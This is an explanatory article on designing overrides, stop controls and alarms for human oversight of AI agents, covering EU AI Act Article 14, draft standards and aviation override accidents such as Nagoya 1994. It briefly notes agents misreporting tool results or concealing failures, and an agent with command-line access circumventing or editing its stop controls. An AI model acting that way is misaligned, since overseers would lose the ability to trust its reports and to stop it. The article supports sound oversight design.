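# Override, interrupt and alarm design for human oversight of AI agents

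## How people supervise automated systems and AI agents

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person can follow what the agent does, change it, stop it, and find out in time when something has gone wrong. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. The overseer is the person assigned to supervise the agent through an interface. An override lets the overseer prevent, oppose or alter the agent's actions without first switching it off. An interrupt stops the agent temporarily or permanently. An alarm signals that a condition needs a person's attention. Pilots and nuclear control-room operators have used similar controls and alarms for decades, under specifications precise enough for engineers to test. Legislators now want something comparable for AI, notably in Article 14 of the European Union's AI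 Act.

### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model alone cannot send an email or move money, so developers wrap it in ordinary software that gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool and adds the result, such as a web page or an error message, to the text that the model reads before producing its next output. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the software reaches a limit on time, cost or steps.

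Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices, and an employee in the finance department oversees it. The agent has access to the company's email, accounts system and bank. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a packaging supplier, with a note saying the supplier has changed banks. In four tool calls, the agent opens the message, looks up the purchase order and finds that the amounts match, replaces the supplier's account number in the accounts system with the new one, and instructs the bank to pay. If a fraudster wrote the note, the company has paid the fraudster through a series of steps that each looked like ordinary bookkeeping.

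Ordinary software sits between the model's output and the tools it uses, so a developer can have that software hold a tool call, such as a payment, until a person approves it. Once the payment tool has run, the bank has received the instruction, and switching off the model does not cancel it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release cannot cover every failure, because developers build agents to be flexible and no one can list all the sequences of actions that may follow. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs. The intermediate steps arrive faster than anyone can properly review them, and it isn't safe to rely on the agent's own account instead, since agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned or produce reports that conceal a failure.

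The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their length with a 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. An update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

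A time horizon measures hours of skilled human work, not how long the agent runs. Most of the tasks are software tasks, and a 50% success rate is far below what a finance department would accept for payments. Models also do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Deciding whether to believe a note about a new bank account is arguably closer to these hard-to-check tasks than to matching an amount against a purchase order.

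### Supervisory control

Long before language models, engineers called this kind of work supervisory control. A person instructs a computer that operates the machinery, then monitors its progress and occasionally steps in. Wickens and colleagues, in an engineering-psychology textbook from Taylor & Francis, credit the concept to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who proposed it in 1978 along with a ten-level scale from fully manual work to full automation.

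Researchers studied remote-controlled undersea equipment, which was difficult to steer directly because of murky water and signal delays. One experimental arm at MIT could take a nut off a bolt by following a stored list of commands. The operator could interrupt it in two ways. Pulling on the control stick returned the arm to manual control, and pressing STOP halted all action until the operator signalled it to continue or stand by.

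In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For the invoice agent, planning means deciding which suppliers the agent may pay, and programming means writing its instructions and setting its spending limit. The overseer monitors by reading the list of pending payments, diagnoses by working out why an account number changed, and intervenes by blocking the transfer. Learning might mean adding a rule that someone phones any supplier who changes banks. A stop button supports intervention, which depends on monitoring and diagnosis because an overseer who does not know that the account number changed has no reason to block the transfer.

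How a person supervises an agent depends a good deal on when they get involved. They can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent as it works with the power to step in, or review its actions afterwards.

With approval of each action, the software holds the tool call and shows the overseer an approval prompt, and nothing happens without a yes. The difficulty is volume. A hundred invoices at four tool calls each make four hundred prompts, and an overseer who reads them all with care may save little time by using an agent. Designers therefore try to pick out the actions that deserve a prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that can be written as:

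ask a person if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

where *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* a confidence threshold and *B* the amount that the agent may spend alone. Suppose the company sets *B* at €5,000 and counts bank transfers as irreversible. The €18,400 payment then triggers a prompt on two grounds. The change of account number may well trigger none, because it costs nothing, anyone can edit it back, and the estimate of success may be high. Yet that is the step on which the fraud depends. Unless the later payment prompt displays the change, the overseer sees a known supplier and an amount that matches the order.

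When the overseer watches instead, the agent proceeds unless the overseer stops it. The overseer has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the moment the bank sends the money. A company can lengthen this time, for instance by holding all payments until four in the afternoon. Reviewing payments afterwards, perhaps the next day, can reveal a pattern that no single payment shows, such as three suppliers changing banks in one week, but it cannot prevent any of the payments under review.

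The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions: in aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the person supplies feedback for training. An employee who clicks "approve" on an invoice could be doing all three at once. The label matters less than whether the agent asks before it acts. If an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control".

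A widely used scheme, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), classifies agents by the user's role, from directing every action to only observing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scheme to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", but summaries of that level differ. In the TrustX version, the agent asks for the user's approval in specified risk scenarios. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the user need only respond when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. An agent that asks for help only when it is stuck would stop at a failed bank login but would pay a fraudulent account number without asking, because nothing blocks the payment.

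### Five acts on one invoice

Discussions of oversight often run together several things that an overseer might do about the same €18,400.

| Act | When | On the invoice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing approval | Before the action, while the agent waits | The overseer answers no to the payment prompt | This payment call does not run; the agent may continue with other work or try another route |
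| Disregarding an output | After the agent gives advice, before anyone acts on it | The agent labels the invoice genuine; the overseer phones the supplier anyway | The advice has no effect |
| Overriding | While the agent is running | The overseer takes this invoice out of the payment run | The agent carries on with the other invoices |
| Interrupting | While the agent is running | The overseer stops the agent | No new tool calls run; work may remain half done |
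| Reversing | After the action | The overseer asks the bank to recall the money | Success depends on the bank and the recipient |

The definition of override comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) applies the word to a crew's attempt to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what an automatic function is doing without first disengaging it. Unlike an interrupt, an override leaves the automation on, and an interface can easily offer one without the other. At the highest level of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. Such a user can interrupt the agent but cannot override it, so they can stop a doubtful payment only by switching off the agent, which stops every other payment too.

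An overseer can disregard the output of a system that gives advice, as when a doctor ignores a risk score. But when an agent passes its conclusions straight to a payment tool, the overseer has no chance to disregard them first and needs another way to intervene.

Interrupting the agent and reversing its actions can each fail in the invoice case. Suppose the overseer stops the agent after the third tool call. No money has moved, but the fraudulent account number is still in the supplier's record, and a colleague who pays the next invoice by hand will send the money to the wrong account. The agent has stopped, but it is not in a safe state, meaning one in which it can be left without causing further harm. If the payment has already gone out, the overseer can only try to reverse it, and the recipient may have emptied the account. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that emergency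 kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions.

### Regulations, guidance and standards

Aviation and nuclear power have written specifications for several of these acts, in documents that differ in legal force.

Section 25.1329 of the US aviation rules, *Flight guidance system* (eCFR), is a binding regulation that covers the autopilot and automatic thrust control of transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners. The FAA introduced the current text in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) to address vulnerabilities in these systems. The section is short and mostly states required outcomes. For instance, the cockpit must show pilots which mode the system is in, and the position of a selector switch does not count as showing it.

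An advisory circular describes one way to comply with a rule, which the regulator will normally accept. The FAA calls *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems*, its circular for section 25.1329, "neither mandatory nor regulatory". A manufacturer may propose another method, and the agency may demand more if it finds that following the circular would not achieve compliance. The circular is much more specific than the rule. It recommends showing active modes and armed modes (those ready to take over) in different colours and positions, with a brief attention-getting cue, such as ten seconds of flashing, when an armed mode becomes active. It generally uses "must" for duties already in the regulations and "should" for advice. The European equivalent is an "acceptable means of compliance", such as the guidance on crew alerting in *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* from EASA, the EU's aviation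 safety agency.

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), better known as NUREG-0700, contains the guidelines that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to evaluate the interfaces between plant personnel and plant systems. It has separate sections on alarm systems, on-screen controls and automation. A companion document, NUREG-0711, contains the review procedures. The guidelines are not themselves legal duties for the plant's designers, but they show designers what reviewers will look for.

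A voluntary standard comes from an industry or standards body and is binding only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes it so. For example, the FAA's circular lists among its related documents ARP5366, a standard on autopilot and autothrust systems from the engineering society SAE. European law gives some voluntary standards extra weight. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU's Official Journal has cited, the law presumes that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

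Aviation and nuclear power are the usual models for oversight interfaces because their regulators had to specify what a person must be able to notice, decide and do in limited time. Under section 25.1329, the automation may not cause hazardous deviations in the flight path even when it malfunctions, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". Safety therefore depends partly on how the pilot responds, and the manufacturer has to support its assumptions about that response. The FAA's circular treats pilot recognition, reaction time and recovery as separate elements when manufacturers validate how crews cope with failures.

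The comparison between a cockpit and a finance department has limits, but the same elements apply to the invoice agent. Its designer would have to show how the overseer would recognise that the account number had changed, how many minutes they would have before the bank sent the money, and which control would hold that one payment.

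## What the law requires of an oversight interface

The EU's AI Act probably would not require an oversight interface for the invoice agent. Article 14, the provision on human oversight, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Screening job applicants puts a system in that class, but paying suppliers does not, even if a company uses the same model and the same email and database tools for both jobs.

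### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. (The Act also has the word "operator", but there it means companies such as providers, deployers and importers, not a person at a console.)

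An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

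A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. This exception does not apply to any system that profiles people. An agent that files job applications by date could therefore stay outside the high-risk class, but one that ranks applicants by likely performance almost certainly could not.

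The invoice agent acts on its own and its payments are hard to undo, but neither feature makes a system high-risk under Article 6. When the Commission adds uses to Annex III, it must weigh, among other criteria, how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and a company's payments to its suppliers would be hard to fit into any of them.

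If a company buys a general-purpose agent for office work and then uses it to rank job applicants, it has changed the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must design oversight into software it did not write. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one.

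Article 14 also does not apply directly to the aviation products that the Act lists. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislature's reasons for the 2026 amendments, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The amendments now treat machinery in a similar way. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

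### Article 14 by its verbs

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, a list that does not mention financial loss from fraud. The article then sets out what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

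A recruitment agent might read 300 applications, rank them, invite the top 20 applicants to an interview and email rejections to the other 280. An employee in the personnel department oversees it.

Under Article 14, the overseer must first be able to understand the agent's capacities and limitations. Article 13 makes this more specific by requiring the instructions for use to state the accuracy the provider measured and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Neither article specifies how well the overseer must understand these things or how anyone would check. Both are harder to determine for an agent than for a scoring program, because what the agent can do depends partly on which tools the deployer has connected.

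Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to monitor the agent's operation to detect and address anomalies. It never mentions alarms, and this is the closest it comes to requiring them. A provider could read it as requiring a signal when something goes wrong, or only a log that the overseer can open. If the agent starts rejecting every applicant with a gap in their employment history, the log will show a long run of ordinary emails. A display of rejection rates for different groups of applicants might reveal the pattern within minutes, but Article 14 doesn't require the provider to build one. It also sets no limit on how long an anomaly may go unnoticed, or on how many agents one person may watch.

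The overseer must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's outputs or actions instead of checking them oneself. This wording requires awareness of the bias but doesn't require the overseer to catch errors, so a warning banner might satisfy it even if everyone who sees the banner still accepts every ranking.

The overseer needs to know what counts as output to interpret it correctly. The Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The ranking of applicants fits easily, but it is less clear whether each tool call leading to the shortlist is also an output. The article refers to the interpretation tools available but sets no standard for their accuracy.

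Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. "Override" here refers to what the system has produced, whereas in aviation it refers to what the automation is doing. For example, an overseer who moves a rejected applicant back onto the shortlist has overridden an output. The article does not require the agent to preserve that change the next time it ranks the applicants, and it sets no deadline for the change to take effect.

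An approval prompt would let the overseer disregard an output before the agent acts on it, but Article 14 does not list approval among the things an overseer must be able to do, and a provider may choose another method. Once the agent has emailed rejections to job applicants, the overseer can only try to reverse them. A second email can withdraw a rejection, but it cannot undo the effect if the applicant has since accepted another job. Article 14 does not require every action to be reversible or set a period during which reversal must remain possible. The Act is stricter in its criteria for extending Annex III, under which the Commission may not treat outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

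The last point in the list is to intervene in the system's operation "or interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Intervening in the operation is close to what aviation calls an override. Because the two options are joined by "or", a provider might argue that an agent whose only control is an emergency off switch meets this requirement. The requirement that oversight be effective counts against that reading, but it doesn't specify which functions the interface must have.

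The article does not specify where the stop button must be, how many steps it may take to reach, how quickly the agent must halt, or whether the control must work when the agent's software has frozen. It also allows a "similar procedure" instead of a button, which might include calling the IT department.

The button or procedure must allow the system to halt "in a safe state", another term that Article 14 does not define. Suppose the overseer stops the recruitment agent after it has sent 140 of the 280 rejections and placed the rest in the mail server's queue. If the stop only blocks new tool calls, the queued messages still go out. If it also empties the queue, only half the applicants have an answer, which may be untidy but leaves time to correct the ranking. The provider has to decide in advance which of these is the safe state, and the Act provides no method for deciding.

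An agent might also get around its controls. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis, cites recital 73 of the Act, under which high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system cannot override and should respond to human intervention. For an agent with command-line access, this would arguably mean keeping the stop function in software that the agent cannot edit. Recitals guide the interpretation of articles but are not binding on their own, and Article 14 contains no such requirement.

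The article sets only one numerical requirement, which an inspector can easily check. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

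Article 14 sets no numerical thresholds, but Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses both, so one might measure how many wrong rankings overseers catch, while another might measure whether the stop button responds to a click. How an authority should judge such tests is an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with empirical tests.

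### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14 divides oversight measures into two types, and a provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, "when technically feasible", and identifies the second for the deployer to carry out. For the recruitment agent, the provider might build a stop control and a one-hour hold on outgoing emails, and instruct the deployer to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejections during that hour.

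The instructions for use must describe all these measures. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it remains free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. The Act does not specify how many overseers there should be, how much time each decision should get or what else an overseer may be doing at the same time.

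This division leaves a gap between what the provider assumes and what the deployer does. The provider may choose a one-hour hold on the assumption that a recruiter will read fifty rejections in that hour. The deployer may assign the review to someone who is interviewing candidates all afternoon. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the training it can expect of the deployer and the presumable context of use, and the technical documentation must assess which oversight measures are needed. These duties are weaker than the duty on aircraft manufacturers to support their assumptions about pilot response. Articles 14 and 26 do not clearly oblige either company to show that someone reads the fifty rejections in the office where the agent runs.

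If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. A stop button that ends one session would not be much help if the company runs the agent in twelve offices. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs let it reconstruct what the agent did but provide little evidence of whether anyone was watching.

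### When the duties begin

Providers and deployers do not have to comply with these rules yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
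| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the legislature delayed full application partly because technical standards arrived late and national authorities were established late, which together would have significantly raised the cost of compliance.

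If a high-risk system is already on the market when its compliance date arrives, Article 111 applies the requirements only after a significant change in its design. Under Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy before that date may keep selling the same type and model unchanged. A provider that sells its first recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

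For agents, much depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers often replace the model inside an agent without changing the product's name or interface. A new model can alter the agent's behavior far more than a new button would, so there is a good case for treating the replacement as significant, but recital 39 does not settle the point.

### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are writing the detail that Article 14 lacks. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, described a planned standard, EN 18229-1, that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March 2026 ISS (2026), Serbia's standards institute, listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, and by May the draft of Part 1 in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. DIN, Germany's standards body, published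 a draft of Part 3 that covers only human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

DIN sells the draft of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from €105.20, but the table of contents is free. Its clause titles are closer to the language of control rooms than Article 14 is. They include "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently recognised that an overseer can be too slow or too busy, neither of which Article 14 mentions.

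The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the recruitment agent, these might mean checking yesterday's rejections, responding when the rejection rate jumps, and watching the ranking as it forms. If the final standard accepts retrospective review for agents that act within seconds, a provider could comply even if no one could prevent a harmful action. The category may equally come with conditions that rule this out, but we can't tell from a clause title.

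Other clauses deal with testing for automation bias and with the functions "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". All four functions begin on pages 22 and 23 of the draft, and the next subject starts on page 24, which leaves room for general requirements but not for anything like the FAA's long circular on one family of aircraft systems. The scope also suggests general requirements. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in no particular sector. A standard for both recruitment software and medical devices can hardly set one reaction time in seconds. It is more likely to require each provider to work out and justify a time for each risk.

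Even a finished standard would carry no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first such citation for high-risk AI on 19 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, not oversight.

The standards bodies' decision-making process is in dispute. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If "Reaction timeframe" turns out to contain the figure or method that defines "effective" oversight in practice, a technical committee will have supplied much of the law's content.

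An international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, is also being developed. It offers guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems for all types of organisation and every stage of a system's life. ISS's *Information technology* (2025) describes it as an extension of ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, and gives 24 November 2025 as the start of the twelve-week ballot on the draft. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German comment period. A provider could use the guidance, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the Act.

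### Spain's interim guide

While the standards are unfinished, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guide to Article 14. It is dated 10 December 2025 and isn't legally binding. It is more definite than the article on several points, and it covers some of the same ground as the European draft:

| Article 14 | Clause titles in the draft from DIN | Measures in the guide from AESIA |
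|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Alert-triggered intervention measures; Continuous monitoring measures | An interface that both technical and non-technical staff can use |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; Testing for automation bias | A "forced error" mode for tests and training |
| Interpret | Output interpretation support for designated persons | Explanations in language suited to each type of user |
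| Disregard, override, reverse | Disregard; Override; Reverse | A person validates each action beforehand, or can reverse it afterwards |
| Intervene, interrupt | Safe state transition | A mechanism for immediate deactivation |

The forced-error mode is the most testable item in the guide. The provider builds a function that makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose, and the deployer uses it before release and in training to see whether overseers notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The guide restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error could lead to an actual mistake in real use. It sets no pass mark, so a hospital whose doctors caught half the planted errors could not tell from the guide whether that was good enough.

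AESIA prefers that a person validate each action before it takes effect. It usually recommends this for high-risk systems even when there are many actions, though it acknowledges that the volume often makes such validation impossible. The alternative it describes is fully automated action that a person can reverse afterwards, which it does not particularly recommend because some harm is hard to undo. Its scheme has no separate category for watching an agent at work and stepping in before an action completes, the arrangement closest to a cockpit. The guide calls for a record of both the action the system proposed or took and the action the person finally carried out. A deployer could use these records to identify an overseer who has never changed anything.

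Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA wants a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately and a continuity plan for restoring the system's work. Immediate deactivation is more demanding than anything in Article 14, but it does not ensure a safe state and can conflict with it. In the insulin example, a system that calculates doses may stop at once while the patient still needs insulin. The safety of the stop then depends on how the continuity plan provides the next dose, perhaps by having a doctor calculate it by hand.

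## Override: changing what automation does while it runs

When a person overrides automation without switching it off, both temporarily control the same aircraft, reactor or file. The FAA defines an override by the crew's intent, and its guidance describes two reasons for one. A pilot may pull hard on the controls because a collision-avoidance system has called for an immediate manoeuvre, or push gently for some time to "assist" an autopilot that seems slow. Both kinds of override must be safe, but the gentle push is harder to design for.

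### Force, trim and transients

Paragraph (l) of section 25.1329 in the eCFR prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Paragraph (m) applies the same rule to automatic thrust and adds that pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force, but neither paragraph sets a numerical limit.

Under the FAA circular, an autopilot may either disengage when a pilot pushes hard enough or stay engaged, in which case the manufacturer has to show that the push is harmless. The threshold for disengaging should reflect an intention to overpower the autopilot, so a pilot who gently bumps the control column while getting into the seat should not disengage it. On some aircraft types the threshold is 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) at the column or wheel, except on approach. For some approaches, landings and go-arounds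 (climbing away from an abandoned landing), the FAA has accepted higher thresholds to reduce nuisance disengagements.

A pilot can also move the aircraft with less force than it takes to disengage the autopilot, and trim matters when this happens. An airliner's horizontal tail has two moving parts. The elevator, a hinged surface at the back, responds at once to the control column. A motor slowly tilts the stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of the elevator, so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling to hold the aircraft steady. Pilots call this trimming, and an autopilot does it automatically.

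If a pilot holds 15 pounds of forward force for half a minute and the autopilot stays on, the autopilot detects that the aircraft is below its intended path and tilts the stabiliser to raise the nose. For a while the push and the tilt cancel out. When the pilot lets go, or the autopilot disengages, the stabiliser is far out of position and the nose pitches up. The circular therefore advises that automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion at disengagement. For autopilots that never disengage under force, manufacturers must also consider what happens if the pilot abruptly releases the controls.

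The rule calls such a disturbance a transient, meaning it isn't consistent with the crew's inputs or the environment. A minor transient doesn't significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can easily deal with it. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries, but the crew must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The rule allows disengagement to cause no more than a minor transient in normal conditions, but permits a significant one in rare or abnormal conditions.

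So it matters whether an override counts as normal. When the FAA drafted the 2006 rule, a commenter in its working group argued that it does not, because override is not the primary way to disengage an autopilot. The manufacturer Dassault also disagreed. It supported reasonable protection against overrides but held that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the system properly. The FAA replied that several accidents and incidents in the previous 15 years had begun with an override, and that pilots do not always follow their training and disconnect the autopilot first. It kept the stricter limit. I think the FAA had the better argument, because a limit that protects only crews who follow the manual would not apply in the cases that prompted the rule.

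The circular also recommends an alert when the autopilot is holding the aircraft in a condition that could surprise the pilot when it disengages, a principle it calls "bark before bite". The alert should come early enough for the pilot to have hands on the controls. The circular separately recommends a timely indication when the automation deviates from the pilot's commands.

### China Airlines flight 140

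On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation board, the flight data showed no failure of the engines, flight controls or structure.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode. Instead, with go-around mode still active, the crew engaged the autopilots, which began trimming the aircraft to climb. The first officer pushed forward to get back down to the path. The flight data in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) give the timing:

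| Seconds after the go lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust begins to rise |
| 13 | Autopilots on, in go-around mode |
| 32 | Stabiliser reaches its full nose-up position |
| 44 | Autopilots off; stabiliser stays where it is |
| 58 | Captain takes the controls |
| 66 | Captain calls for a go-around |
| 80 | Stall warning |

The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study of the accident for engineers, explains why the override was dangerous. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the control wheel disconnected the autopilot. Airbus had made an exception for the land and go-around modes, in which the pilot could overpower the autopilot's elevator commands but no amount of force would disconnect its control of the stabiliser. The operating manual described this override as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour, but also warned that the autopilot would keep trimming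 against the pilot and that this could become hazardous.

The push seemed to work for a time, and the aircraft came back down towards its path. Meanwhile, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up. The first officer tried the trim switch on the control wheel to relieve the force, but it had no effect with the autopilot on. The NTSB noted that trimming by switch normally made a "whooler" sound, while the autopilot's trimming made none. The stabiliser's position indicators were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' forward view, and the cockpit was dark.

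Switching off the autopilots left the stabiliser in its full nose-up position. As the aircraft slowed, a protective function called alpha floor automatically added thrust to prevent a stall. Because the engines hang below the wings, extra thrust also raises the nose. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position, could not hold the nose down, and attempted a go-around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell.

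The FAA study describes three earlier, similar events on A300s and A310s, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 event, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots, then went through four cycles of climbing and diving before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot under a 15-kilogram force in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair.

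Opinions differ on how much of this was a training problem. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought that a crew who fully understood the override would have disengaged the autopilot and flown by hand. It recommended more training for China Airlines, but it also thought routine training could only help so much with rarely used functions in an emergency, and it asked for a review of the design. The NTSB put more weight on the design. It thought the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if an alert had told the crew that the stabiliser was moving. Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several such ways at any altitude and in any mode. The NTSB recommended the same for the A300 and A310, and objected that Airbus's software change did not add this protection below 400 feet.

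In its 2006 rulemaking, the FAA cites three accidents, including Nagoya, and the recommendations that followed them. But for Nagoya it cites the wrong recommendation, A-92-035, instead of A-94-164 to A-94-166. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), which contains A-92-035, came out almost two years before the Nagoya crash. It followed an autopilot fault, with no override involved, in which a Boeing 747 rolled slowly past 90 degrees at night without the crew noticing. The mistake does not weaken the rule. One of the other two accidents the FAA cites is more relevant to override. In 1996 an American Airlines MD-11 pitched up suddenly during a descent, injuring four people, and the NTSB asked for new autopilots that prevent upsets when pilots make manual inputs.

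### Who has the final say

Alpha floor is an example of envelope protection, a group of functions that keep an aircraft within limits on speed, bank angle, angle of attack and structural load. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls. Many of these functions also work when the pilot is flying by hand, so the question of override comes up even with the autopilot off.

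Manufacturers have answered this question differently. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the A320, the computers normally keep the aircraft within hard limits, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limit. The A300 at Nagoya was an older design without such hard limits.

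The argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can't judge exactly where a stall begins. With a hard limit, a pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can safely give. Special conditions for one aircraft with such a limit, published in the Federal Register, require that nothing in the aircraft's behaviour deter the pilot from holding the control on its stop, and that the response not be unduly slow. The pilot must also always be able to reduce the angle of attack in the conventional way, so the hard limit applies only in the dangerous direction.

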